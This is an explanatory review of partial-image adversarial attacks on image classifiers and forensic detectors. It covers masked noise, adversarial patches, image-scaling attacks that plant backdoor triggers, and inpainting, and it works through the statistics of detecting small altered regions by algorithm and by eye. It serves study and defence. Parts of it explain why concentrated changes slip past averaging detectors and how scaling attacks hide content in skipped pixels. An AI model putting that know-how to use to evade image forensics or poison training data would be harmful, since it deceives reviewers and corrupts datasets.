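# Partial-image adversarial attacks and their detection by algorithms and people

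## What a partial-image attack is and how detection is measured

A partial-image attack, or local attack, alters only one region of an image to make a machine misread the image or a viewer believe something false about it. A whole-image attack, or global attack, spreads its changes over every part of the image. Most research has dealt with whole-image attacks, as Reddy and Gujral note in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025).

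A partial-image attack changes only part of an image. Several experiments have found that detectors, the algorithms that try to separate altered or generated images from untouched ones, do much worse when the change is local. Far fewer experiments have asked people to point to the altered region, so there is less evidence on whether people do better. The studies also differ in what the experimenters changed, what they asked the detector or the person to do, and how they counted success, so two figures that seem to conflict may measure different things.

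### Adversarial examples and masks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify or misbehave once the model is in use. Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces $L_p$ Norms of Adversarial Examples*, give the usual formal version. Take a model $f$, an image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$. The copy is an adversarial example if

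$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \ne f(x').$$

The first condition keeps the copy close to the original by limiting the size of the change to a budget $\varepsilon$. The second means that the model gives the two images different labels. The value of $p$ determines how the size is measured. With $p = 0$ the norm counts the changed values, with $p = 2$ it is the straight-line distance between the two images, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single value. The choice of $p$ matters for local attacks, which can be small on one measure and large on another. When Ozbulak and colleagues restricted noise to a central square, the average straight-line distance usually fell while the largest single change rose.

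A whole-image attack adds noise $N$ to the entire picture. To make it local, the attacker multiplies the noise by a mask $M$, a map of the same shape as the image that holds 1 where the attack may act and 0 everywhere else:

$$x' = x + (N * M).$$

The asterisk stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so a pixel is unchanged where the mask is 0. The size of a mask is its share of the image area, which varies widely between experiments. Reddy and Gujral applied noise to 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the pixels, and even their smallest mask is large compared with many of the patches and edits other researchers have studied.

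Researchers also score a detector by comparing its output with the true mask. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026) defines this mask as 1 for each manipulated pixel and 0 for each authentic one. The detector must predict the mask from the image alone, giving each pixel a value between 0 and 1.

The mask used to score detectors can be wrong, because editing software may leave some pixels inside it almost unchanged or alter pixels outside it. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (2026) reports that scoring by the mask alone misjudges detectors on very small edits and on changes beyond the mask's edge. One alternative is to compare the original and edited images directly. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) does this as a check on its main results, counting a pixel as altered only if its average colour value changed by more than half of the possible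 range.

### Four kinds of local change

The simplest kind is masked noise, which applies the formula above directly. The attacker computes the noise with the same procedures used for whole-image attacks, and the mask limits it to the chosen region.

An adversarial patch is a small region of crafted pixels that changes a model's output. The attacker does not try to keep the pixels close to their original values, so the patch is usually visible. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes patches as printed stickers or posters that an attacker can place in a real scene. *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes spectacle frames that mislead a face-recognition system. That paper uses "partial" for an attack that works on only a few labels and "universal" for one that works on arbitrary inputs. Both kinds occupy a small region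 of the image, so both are partial-image attacks in the sense used here.

An image-scaling attack alters a large image so that different content appears once software shrinks it for a model. In the local version that Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) studied in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, the shrunken image looks as it should except in one limited area. Their standard example is a black box of 225 pixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, less than 0.5% of its area. The box is a backdoor pattern, a mark that triggers behaviour the attacker planted in the model by tampering with its training data. NIST classes such tampering as poisoning because it happens during training, and reserves the term adversarial example for inputs to a finished model. The person who needs to find the box may therefore be checking a dataset, long before any model misclassifies an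 image.

Inpainting replaces a masked region with newly generated content, for example to change the nose on a face or remove a car from a street. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) distinguishes masked inpainting, in which a mask limits the area to change, from full regeneration of the image. The distinction is less clear in practice. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) point out in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that a common family of inpainting tools slightly re-renders the whole picture, so the change is strictly local only after background restoration, which puts the original pixels back outside the mask.

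Inpainting is usually meant to deceive people rather than change a classifier's label. Results on detecting it are still relevant because the detector faces the same difficulty as with a patch or masked noise. Most of the image is authentic, and the detector isn't told where the altered region is or how large it is. Inpainting also allows a comparison between machines and people. Nebioglu and colleagues tested detectors on inpainted images and ran a perceptual study with 153 participants. However, a detector's score on inpainting is a poor predictor of its score on masked noise, because a generator leaves its own texture in the region it fills, while masked noise disturbs the photograph's existing texture.

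### Noticing, locating and deciphering

"Detecting" an attack can mean any of three tasks. Image-level detection is deciding whether an image was altered, and localisation is identifying which region was altered. The third task is recognising what the change does to a model, for instance that a speckled corner makes a classifier label the image as a milk can.

Evaluations of detection algorithms often require only image-level detection. The *Open Media Forensics Challenge 2022 Evaluation Plan* (Guan, Lee and Diduch, 2022) describes a public competition in which a detector must give each image one confidence score, while a map of the altered region is "encouraged but not required". A detector can therefore rank well for reasons unrelated to the altered region.

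Human observers need to be asked separately whether an image was altered and where. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) first asked whether a photograph had been digitally altered. Participants could answer "no", "yes" if they could see exactly where, or "yes" if they could not. In the first experiment, those who answered "yes" then saw the photograph under a grid of nine boxes and picked the one containing the alteration. In the second, everyone picked from twelve boxes, even after answering "no", because a person who does not believe a photograph was altered may still guess the right region.

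The two tasks also have different chance levels. Guessing gives a score of 50% on the yes-or-no question. On the grid, the researchers' simulation put chance at 24% in the first experiment and 17% in the second, since an alteration covered about two boxes on average. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on the yes-or-no question but well above chance on the grid.

Looking at a region is different from both. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) tracked the gaze of 59 people through their webcams while they judged whether images had been edited with AI, and used the inpainting mask to tell when they were looking at the edit. Such a gaze record can show that a person looked at the altered pixels and still called the image genuine.

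Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can recognise a change's effect. They told participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers about pictures, and asked them to guess the machine's answer. One experiment used a local attack on 22 photographs, with noise in the bottom right corner produced by a method that can succeed while disturbing about 2% of the pixels. Participants chose between the machine's label and a random label from the same set, each shown with example pictures. Individually, 87% of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance, and participants as a group did so for each of the 22 images.

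*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), a reply, disputes the general conclusion. It attributes much of the agreement on adversarial images to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. It reports that agreement fell to near chance when experimenters controlled for such factors. Either way, the task gives little information about detection, because participants knew from the start that these images had produced odd answers and so did not have to notice that anything was wrong.

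### Measures of detection

Image-level detection has four possible outcomes. *Beyond detection rate*, an introduction to signal detection theory for research on sustained attention, calls them hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The hit rate is the share of altered images that the detector or person flags. The false-positive rate is the share of untouched images that they flag by mistake. Neither rate means much alone, since flagging every image gives a hit rate of 100%.

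Balanced accuracy combines the two. It is the average of the hit rate and the share of untouched images correctly passed:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(H + 1 - F),$$

where $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. When a test contains as many altered images as untouched ones, it equals ordinary accuracy. An accuracy of 75% sounds like three attacks found out of four. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it means something else:

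| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Untouched images | 1 | 99 | 100 |

The detector classifies 150 of 200 images correctly (75%), but it finds 51 of the 100 attacks. The other 99 correct answers are untouched images that it did not flag. A detector that never flags anything would score 50% on the same test.

Quiring and colleagues ran a test close to this case, with 585 attack images and 585 clean ones, and set each detector's threshold to give about 1% false positives. One of their methods for local attacks reached an average accuracy of 76.38% with 0.93% false positives. Solving the formula for $H$ gives a hit rate of about 54%. They say this family of methods detects "at least three out of four attacks", which matches the accuracy but not the hit rate.

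All these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which a detector flags an image, but the AUROC does not. NIST describes the receiver operating characteristic as a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate; each point corresponds to one threshold. The AUROC is the area under that curve, and it equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen altered image above a randomly chosen untouched one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is the primary metric in the competition that Guan and colleagues describe.

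Psychologists more often report d-prime, which measures how well an observer separates two classes, whatever the observer's readiness to answer "altered". *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The simple form of the theory assumes that altered and untouched images each produce a bell-shaped spread of evidence, with equal widths, and d-prime is the distance between the two peaks. At 0 the curves coincide and the observer cannot tell the classes apart.

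The detector in the table has a d-prime of about 2.35. An observer with a hit rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 12% has the same d-prime, but a balanced accuracy of 88%, compared with the detector's 75%. The two separate altered from untouched images equally well, but the detector has a stricter threshold for flagging an image. If its scores follow the simple theory, its AUROC is about 0.95. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore miss half of the attacks at the threshold used in practice, so the hit rate at a stated false-positive rate is more useful for practical purposes.

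Localisation needs its own scores because untouched pixels usually far outnumber altered ones. *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) notes that the area under the curve can overstate a detector's performance for this reason, and uses the F1 score instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of marked pixels that are altered, and recall, the share of altered pixels the detector marks.

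Suppose an attack covers 1% of a picture and every altered pixel scores higher than 95% of the untouched ones, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.95. A threshold low enough to catch the whole attack also marks the other 5% of untouched pixels, and a reviewer looking at the marked area would see about five untouched pixels for every altered one. The F1 score at that threshold is about 0.29.

### Who reviews images

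A reviewer is a person who inspects images for signs of alteration. In 2017, Nightingale and colleagues wrote that people still made the vast majority of authenticity judgements by eye, including those about courtroom evidence and images in newspapers and magazines.

People who check training data look for planted images in large collections. Quiring and colleagues explain why they need detection as well as prevention. A safer scaling algorithm makes an image-scaling attack harmless but does not reveal that anyone attempted one, and a team that uses public images or releases its own may need to know whether it can trust the set. Detection also needs a very low false-positive rate. At 1%, a reviewer would have to check 10,000 images from a collection of a million clean ones.

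Content moderators decide whether a picture may stay on a platform, often based on the picture and the post around it. Forensic analysts have more time per image but don't always have more information. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) describes an analyst who receives a single image with no record of its origin and must decide whether someone manipulated its background, "ideally indicating where".

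Radiologists read medical scans for signs of disease and do not normally check whether the scans are authentic. Adding or erasing a small lesion in a scan would be a partial-image attack on their diagnosis. A warning that part of the scan is false would help them little unless it also showed which part.

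## Why statistics make a small altered region hard to detect

A detector has to turn measurements from all over an image into one score. If it averages them, it divides a local change by the area of the whole image, an effect called dilution. For example, an attack that raises the measurements by 1 unit over 1% of the image raises the average by only 0.01 units.

Averaging also reduces noise, so the loss is smaller than that figure suggests. Suppose a detector cuts an image into $n$ patches and gives each a score. In an untouched image, the scores are independent and follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack raises the score by $a$ in $k$ of the patches. The average rises by $ka/n$, while its noise has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the d-prime of an averaging detector is

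$$d' = \frac{ka/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{ka}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Comparing a local attack with a whole-image attack requires a measure of total strength. A common choice is energy, the sum of the squared shifts, $E = ka^2$. With the energy fixed, the averaging detector's d-prime is $d' = \sqrt{kE/n}$. Concentrating the energy of a whole-image attack in 1% of the image therefore shifts each altered patch ten times as far but cuts d-prime to a tenth.

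### The same energy, spread out or concentrated

This example uses a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patches, and every detector's threshold is set to give 1% false positives. A shift of 0.5 in every patch has a total energy of 1,024 × 0.25 = 256. To have the same total energy, ten patches must each shift by $\sqrt{25.6}$, about 5.06.

The averaging detector flags an image when its average is more than 2.33 standard deviations above zero. The spread attack moves the average by 16 standard deviations, so the detector finds it almost every time. The concentrated attack moves it by 10 × 5.06 / 32 = 1.58 standard deviations, so the detector finds it only when noise adds more than the remaining 0.75, which happens about 23% of the time.

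A different detector might use the maximum rule, which looks only at the highest patch score. Its threshold has to be higher, because any of the 1,024 patches could cause a false alarm. If each patch had a 1% false-positive rate, about ten patches would exceed the threshold in a typical untouched image. To keep the rate at 1% per image, each patch may exceed the threshold in only about one in 100,000 untouched images, which puts the threshold at 4.27.

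A patch shifted by 0.5 rarely exceeds the threshold, so the maximum rule detects the spread attack only 8% of the time, even though the attack shifts 1,024 patches. A patch shifted by 5.06 exceeds the threshold 79% of the time, and the chance that all ten such patches stay below it is about two in ten million.

| Altered patches | Shift in each | Energy | Hit rate, averaging | Hit rate, maximum rule |
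|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 256 | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 256 | over 99% | 32% |
| 32 | 2.83 | 256 | 69% | 92% |
| 10 | 5.06 | 256 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.2% | 1.5% |

The last row describes an attack that is confined to a region but is no stronger there, as when whole-image noise is masked outside the region and left unchanged inside it. Both detectors then flag only slightly more than 1% of altered images, which is close to the rate at which they wrongly flag unaltered ones.

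A detector built to find changes across a whole image works less well when the change is confined to a small region. Confining the change can help a detector that searches the image, for example patch by patch, but only if the change gets stronger as the region gets smaller.

No other way of combining the scores would rescue the last case. If the ten patches could be anywhere, a standard inequality limits the hit rate $H$ of any detector with false-positive rate $F$:

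$$H \le F + \sqrt{\chi^2 F(1-F)}, \qquad \chi^2 \le \left(1 + \tfrac{10}{1024}(e-1)\right)^{10} - 1 \approx 0.18.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the scores of altered images differ from those of untouched ones. At $F = 1\%$, the hit rate can be at most about 5%.

A detector that knew which ten patches to check would do far better, because it could add up those ten scores and ignore the rest. Its d-prime would be $10/\sqrt{10} = 3.16$ and its hit rate about 80%. A detector that doesn't know the location cannot separate the evidence in those patches from the noise elsewhere.

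Partial knowledge of the altered region helps somewhat. If the ten patches form a block of known shape with about 1,000 possible positions, a detector can add up the scores at each position and take the largest total, which gives a hit rate of at least 13%. This case is closer to practice than ten scattered patches because real alterations usually form connected regions.

The maximum rule's threshold rises slowly with the number of places searched, from 4.27 for 1,024 places to 5.61 for a million. This hardly matters for a very strong local change, but a large search can miss a change of 3 or 4 standard deviations that would be obvious to someone checking only one place.

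### When sparse signals are detectable at all

Statisticians have studied the same problem in general form. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, consider $n$ independent measurements, nearly all of them pure noise. A small fraction $\varepsilon$ may have a raised mean $\mu$, and nobody knows which ones. They write

$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r \log n},$$

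so $\beta$ describes how rare the raised values are and $r$ how strong they are. They consider $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1, where fewer than about $\sqrt{n}$ values are raised. Raised values this rare have no noticeable effect on a sum. They also take $r$ below 1, which leaves the typical raised value lower than the largest value that noise produces by itself.

Detection is still possible in part of this range. There is a boundary,

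$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4}, \\ (1 - \sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1. \end{cases}$$

Once $n$ is large enough, the best possible test makes almost no errors if $r$ is above the boundary, but every test fails if $r$ is below it. Ten patches out of 1,024 correspond to $\beta \approx 0.67$, which puts the boundary at a shift of about 1.5. The shift of 1 in the example is below that, and the shift of 5.06 is far above it. The boundary describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit, so it is only a rough guide for 1,024 patches.

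The best test requires knowing $\beta$ and $r$ in advance, which a detector never does. Donoho and Jin show that a method called higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without that knowledge. The idea comes from a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would give 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels $\alpha$ and keeps the largest surplus:

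$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left[(\text{fraction significant at } \alpha) - \alpha\right]}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

One simulation used a million values, with 1,000 of them raised by about 2.04. A surplus is easiest to detect above twice that shift, near 4.07. An untouched set has about 23 values above that level and an altered set has about 44, a surplus of more than four standard deviations. No single value has to stand out, since noise alone often produces values of 5 in a set that large.

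The maximum rule performs as well as higher criticism when $\beta$ is at least 3/4, and worse below that. In the large-$n$ theory, taking the largest of 1,024 patch scores is therefore as good as higher criticism if at most about five patches are altered. For a million separate pixels, the limit is about 30 altered pixels. A detector searching for a larger but fainter region should count moderately high scores as well as look for an extreme one.

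The theory's guarantees can require enormous samples. In one case that Donoho and Jin calculate, with $\beta = 1/2$ and $r = 0.05$, the expected surplus at a million values is 1.64, below the cutoff of about 2.29. At ten billion values, the expected surplus is 2.29, still below the cutoff of 2.50.

The independence assumption is also unrealistic for photographs, where neighbouring patches resemble each other. Later work, listed in the review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), extended higher criticism to correlated noise. The basic method also counts high scores regardless of their position, so it does not use the fact that altered patches tend to be next to each other.

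### Spreading or concentrating hidden data

Steganography is hiding data in ordinary-looking files, often photographs, and steganalysis is the attempt to detect it. Ker (2006), in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, asks how to divide a fixed amount of hidden data among $N$ images. An opponent runs a detector on every image and pools the results to decide whether any image contains hidden data. The images correspond to the patches in the example above.

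The sender hides data in a fraction $r$ of the images (a different $r$ from Donoho and Jin's) and fills a proportion $p$ of the capacity of each image used. The sender has a fixed amount of data to hide, so the product $rp = B$ is fixed. Ker assumes that the detector estimates $p$ for each image, with an error that doesn't depend on $p$.

Against an opponent who averages, the sender's choice makes no difference, because the average shift is $rp = B$ either way. In the worked example, concentration cut the averaging detector's hit rate from nearly 100% to 23% because the example fixed energy rather than payload. Confining an attack to a hundredth of the area multiplies the local shift by ten if energy is fixed, but by a hundred if payload is fixed. The spread attack in the example had a total shift of 512. If ten patches had to produce that total, each would shift by 51.2, and averaging would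 find both attacks equally well. Dilution therefore helps an attacker only if an attack on a smaller region can succeed with less total change.

Other pooling rules favour one extreme or the other:

- An opponent who counts the images with a positive estimate gives a large estimate no more weight than a small one. The sender should fill a few images completely.
- Against a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit "some images contain hidden data" and "none do", the sender should spread a very small payload over every image and concentrate a larger one.

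Ker tested these predictions on 14,000 photographs, in groups of up to 4,000, with tens of millions of simulated embeddings and detections. Averaging was generally the best rule for the opponent at the payloads tested. Against the likelihood-ratio test, the sender did best by concentrating the payload, although spreading it became competitive at the smallest payload. Ker also briefly tried joining the images into one montage and running a single detector on it. This performed like averaging, but slightly worse.

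If the detector's errors have finite variance, the total amount of data a sender can hide at a constant risk of detection grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of images. A hundred times as many images can therefore hide only ten times as much data. The square root arises for the same reason as in the averaging formula, because evidence accumulates in proportion to $N$ while noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$.

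Two problems that Ker found in real detectors also apply to altered regions. The first is bias. A detector reported about 0.5% hidden data in some kinds of image that contained none. Pooling many images makes this error look like strong evidence of hidden data, because it is indistinguishable from a small payload spread over all of them. A concentrated payload is easier to tell from bias because only a few images differ from the rest. Similarly, a detector of whole-image change needs a reference for untouched images, whereas a detector of local change can compare parts of the same image.

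The second problem is extreme errors. In Ker's main experiment, the detector's errors followed a distribution with much heavier tails than the normal, so heavy that its variance was infinite. Such tails make averaging reduce error more slowly, and they harm the maximum rule more. If patch scores followed a t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which Ker gives as typical of such detectors, the 1% threshold would be about 7 units for a single patch and about 226 for the largest of 1,024 patches. For normal noise, the thresholds are 2.33 and 4.27. A local search therefore works well only if untouched patches rarely produce extreme scores.

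Ker suggests that clustering changes within a single image might also be safer, but calls the analogy imperfect. The best distribution still depends on the opponent. In *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2021) study senders who use a detector's output to divide the payload. They compare three pooling strategies and report substantial gains in security over an earlier method that ignored the detector.

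### People who do not know where to look

A person inspecting a picture also has to search many places. Signal detection theory offers an explanation for much of the difficulty. Each item produces a noisy response in the visual system, and the viewer relies on the largest response. With more items, noise is more likely to produce a response larger than the target's, even if the viewer sees every item as clearly as before. This explanation is simpler than an older theory of visual search, which holds that people find some targets at a glance but must move their attention from item to item to find the rest.

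Verghese (2001), in *Visual Search and Attention*, calculates this model's predictions for a viewer who sees two displays and must say which contains the target. When the target looks very different from the other items, predicted accuracy is 99.9% with one item per display and 99.6% with 32. When it looks similar, predicted accuracy falls from 92.3% with one item to 77.8% with eight and 68.0% with 32.

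Eckstein, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *A signal detection model predicts the effects of set size*, give the formula behind such predictions. With $n$ items per display and a d-prime of $d'$ between the target and any other item, the probability of choosing the right display is

$$P_c = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[g(x-d')\,G^{n-1}(x) + (n-1)\,g(x)\,G^{n-2}(x)\,G(x-d')\right] G^{n}(x)\,dx,$$

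where $g$ is the normal curve and $G$ the probability of a value below $x$. The first term in the brackets covers cases in which the target produces the largest response. The second covers cases in which another item in the same display does. In those cases the viewer chooses the right display because of noise in the wrong place.

These lucky answers are common. With 32 items per display, there are 63 non-targets, each equally likely to produce the largest response, and 31 of them are in the display with the target. If accuracy is 68.0%, the target produces the largest response in only 37% of trials. The other 31 percentage points come from non-targets in the right display. With eight items per display, the target accounts for 58 percentage points and non-targets for 19. If people judge photographs in a similar way, their accuracy at saying which of two pictures was altered will overstate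 their ability to point to the alteration.

*Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* (Zhang and Geisler, 2025) measured how much worse people detect a target when they don't know where it might appear. Four observers saw 19 patches of visual noise for a quarter of a second, and in half of the trials one patch contained a small striped target. When a circle marked the only patch where the target could appear, the average d-prime was 2.17 and accuracy was 84.2%. When the target could be in any patch, d-prime fell to 1.22 and accuracy to 69.8%. Part of that drop occurred because the task was also harder, since observers had to click on the target's location and a click on the wrong patch counted as an error.

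The observers did slightly better than the researchers' ideal searcher, which made the best possible use of independent responses from the 19 patches, so poor searching did not cause their loss of accuracy. Zhang and Geisler attribute the small advantage to noise that the locations share, which lowers performance at a single marked location but cancels out when a viewer compares locations. They also found that very crude rules come close to the ideal, so people do not need to know how well they see in each part of the visual field. These results imply that the observers would have gained a lot from information about the location but little from better search technique.

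Uncertainty about location also affects confidence. Baldassi, Megna and Burr (2006), in *Visual Clutter Causes High-Magnitude Errors*, asked observers which way a striped patch was tilted, and by how much. When the patch appeared alone, observers who got the direction wrong usually reported a slight tilt and had little confidence. When it appeared among 15 upright patches, observers who got the direction wrong reported strong tilts with confidence. The average tilt reported in these errors was about four times as large as when the patch appeared alone.

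The maximum rule predicts this result, because the largest of many noisy responses is large even when it is wrong. When Baldassi and colleagues showed all 16 patches but marked the relevant one beforehand, the strong false tilts disappeared, so the effect depends on how many items a person monitors rather than how many are visible. A reviewer who scans a whole photograph may also find a convincing flaw in an untouched area.

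Signal detection models fit simple searches well, and *The psychophysics of visual search* (2000) concludes that they explain such searches without assuming limited capacity or item-by-item processing. Photographs are a harder case because a reviewer usually doesn't know exactly what the target looks like or where it could be. The observers in these experiments knew exactly what it looked like, and in Zhang and Geisler's study they also knew the 19 places where it could be. Zhang and Geisler note that people fall below the ideal when a target may come from many categories or when the task demands much memory or thought. On the other hand, reviewers can look for longer than a quarter of a second and move their eyes.

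The maximum rule is an approximation. Eckstein and colleagues say it is not the ideal strategy, although it predicts human results on many tasks. An ideal observer deciding only whether a target is present would combine the evidence from every location.

### Restoring the background

Nebioglu and colleagues approach detectability from another direction, by comparing the full range of real images with the full range of altered ones. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(P\|Q)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. They split each image into the background, outside the mask, and the foreground, inside it. The chain rule for the divergence then gives

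$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = D_{bg} + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{fg|bg}\right].$$

The first term measures how unusual the altered images' backgrounds are. The second measures how unusual the foreground is, given its background, averaged over real backgrounds.

Ordinary inpainting also re-renders the background, so it can contribute to both the foreground and background terms. Restoring the background sets $D_{bg}$ to zero, which leaves only the foreground term.

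The foreground term may grow, however. Newly generated content can match a re-rendered background better than it matches the original one, so restoration may make the filled region stand out. The argument therefore requires an assumption, that the background term removed is larger than any increase in the foreground term:

$$D_{bg}(\text{std}) > \mathbb{E}\left[D_{fg|bg}(\text{ex})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{fg|bg}(\text{std})\right],$$

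where "std" stands for standard inpainting and "ex" for inpainting with the background restored. Nebioglu and colleagues state this as a hypothesis. It can fail when the mask covers nearly the whole image and little background is left to restore. They report that it held in their data for masks of up to about 80% of the image area, which includes 99% of their benchmark.

If the assumption holds, restoration lowers the total divergence. Pinsker's inequality connects this to accuracy. With equal numbers of real and altered images, the accuracy of the best possible detector satisfies

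$$\text{Acc}^* \le \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}(P\|Q)}{8}}.$$

A smaller divergence lowers the upper bound on accuracy, but the best accuracy does not necessarily fall. At a divergence of 2 or more, the bound is uninformative because it allows an accuracy of 100%. Below 2, the true accuracy may be well under the bound, and a smaller divergence can even go with a higher accuracy.

Suppose 10% of real images contain a certain speck, and a detector can use no other evidence. One editing tool produces the speck once in $10^{20}$ images. The divergence is about 4.3, but the best possible accuracy is only 55%, because most real images lack the speck too. A second tool produces the speck in half of its images, which gives a divergence of only about 0.37 but a best possible accuracy of 70%.

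The divergence argument explains what evidence restoration removes and why this should make detection harder. Experiments with real detectors are needed to show whether accuracy falls and by how much, and they found large drops on inpainted images.

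## Image-scaling attacks on the whole image and on part of it

Researchers can use image-scaling attacks to compare whole-image and local changes directly, because they can make both from the same photographs by the same method and run the same detectors on them. When Quiring and colleagues did this in 2023, several detectors were nearly perfect on whole-image attacks but no better than chance on local ones. The way software shrinks images explains the difference.

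### How a few pixels control the shrunken image

Many image classifiers accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, a standard image-recognition network, takes 224 by 224 pixels, so software must first shrink larger photographs. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) showed how an attacker can exploit this step. The attack worked on commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the attacker didn't know the shrinking algorithm or the target size.

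The explanation came from Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. A shrinking algorithm computes each pixel of the small image from a window of pixels in the large one. The windows are a fixed distance apart, which equals the scaling ratio $\beta$, the large image's width divided by the small one's. The width of the window itself, $\sigma$, depends on the algorithm. If $\beta$ is larger than $\sigma$, there are gaps between the windows, and pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. The share of pixels that do have an effect is at most

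$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v},$$

where $h$ and $v$ stand for the horizontal and vertical directions.

When software shrinks an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, a ratio of 4, nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each 4-by-4 block, so it uses only one pixel in 16. Bilinear scaling in the libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow has a window two pixels wide and uses at most one pixel in four. Their bicubic scaling has a window four pixels wide, so it skips no pixels at this ratio, although it gives little weight to those near the edge of the window. At larger ratios it skips pixels too.

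An attacker therefore needs to change only the pixels that the scaling algorithm gives weight to. These pixels are sparse, so the large image still looks much like the original, but they determine the entire small image. The attack depends only on the scaling algorithm and the output size, not on the model.

In a local attack, the attacker changes only the pixels in one area that affect the shrunken image. The main trigger in the 2023 experiments, the black box of 225 pixels, covers about 0.45% of the shrunken image. With nearest-neighbour scaling from 896 by 896 pixels, the attacker would need to change only 225 of 802,816 pixels, or 0.03% of the image that a reviewer sees.

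### Peaks in the frequency spectrum

The changed pixels are evenly spaced, and even spacing is easy to see in an image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Consider one row of $m$ pixels that nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks to $m' = m/\beta$. Let $h$ be the change that would turn the row into the attacker's content if it applied to every pixel. The attack applies it only to every $\beta$-th pixel, and the spectrum of the result is

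$$\hat\Delta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=0}^{\beta-1}\hat h(u - k m').$$

The spectrum of $h$ thus appears $\beta$ times, at intervals of $m'$. For a row of 896 pixels shrunk to 224, the copies are centred at frequencies 0, 224, 448 and 672. An ordinary photograph is strongest near frequency 0, so the other copies tend to stand out as peaks. A defender can calculate the peaks' positions from the two image sizes alone. With bilinear and bicubic scaling, the attacker changes more pixels, but still on a regular grid, so Quiring and colleagues use the same positions for those algorithms. A scaling ratio that is not a whole number adds secondary peaks but does not move the main ones.

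According to the formula, the height of the peak at the centre of each copy equals the sum of all the pixel changes. A local attack changes fewer pixels, so it usually produces lower peaks, which are harder for a frequency detector to detect. Moving the altered region elsewhere in the image does not change the height of the peaks, so the detector does not have to search for the region, but it also gives no indication of where the region is.

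The 2023 study introduced two detectors based on these peaks. "Peak spectrum" averages the strength of the spectrum in small windows around the expected positions and ranks that average against the whole spectrum. "Peak distance" finds the strongest point in the area around each expected position and measures its distance from that position. Attacks produce high ranks and short distances.

Knowing the positions of the peaks matters because untouched photographs can also have peaks, for example from the evenly spaced bars of a radiator grille. An earlier rule from *Decamouflage* (2020) counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum and flagged any image with more than one. Its accuracy in the 2023 tests was 50%, even on whole-image attacks.

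### Comparing pixels, first everywhere and then patch by patch

Spatial detectors work directly on the pixels. The main method in *Decamouflage* shrinks an image, enlarges the result to the original size and compares it with the original. This resizing blurs an untouched photograph but leaves it recognisable, whereas it turns an attacked one into the hidden picture. *Decamouflage* rejected colour histograms for this comparison, but in the 2023 tests a histogram comparison was 98.85% accurate on whole-image attacks.

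The clean filter is meant to undo the attack instead. It replaces each pixel that the scaling algorithm uses with the median of nearby pixels that the algorithm does not use, then measures how much the image changed. In an untouched photograph, the median is close to the pixel it replaces, so the image changes little.

PSNR and SSIM are two common measures of the difference between the images. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts the mean squared difference to decibels. A higher value means a closer match, and an increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared difference is ten times smaller. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure. Both normally produce a single number for the whole image, so a change in 0.45% of the area barely affects it.

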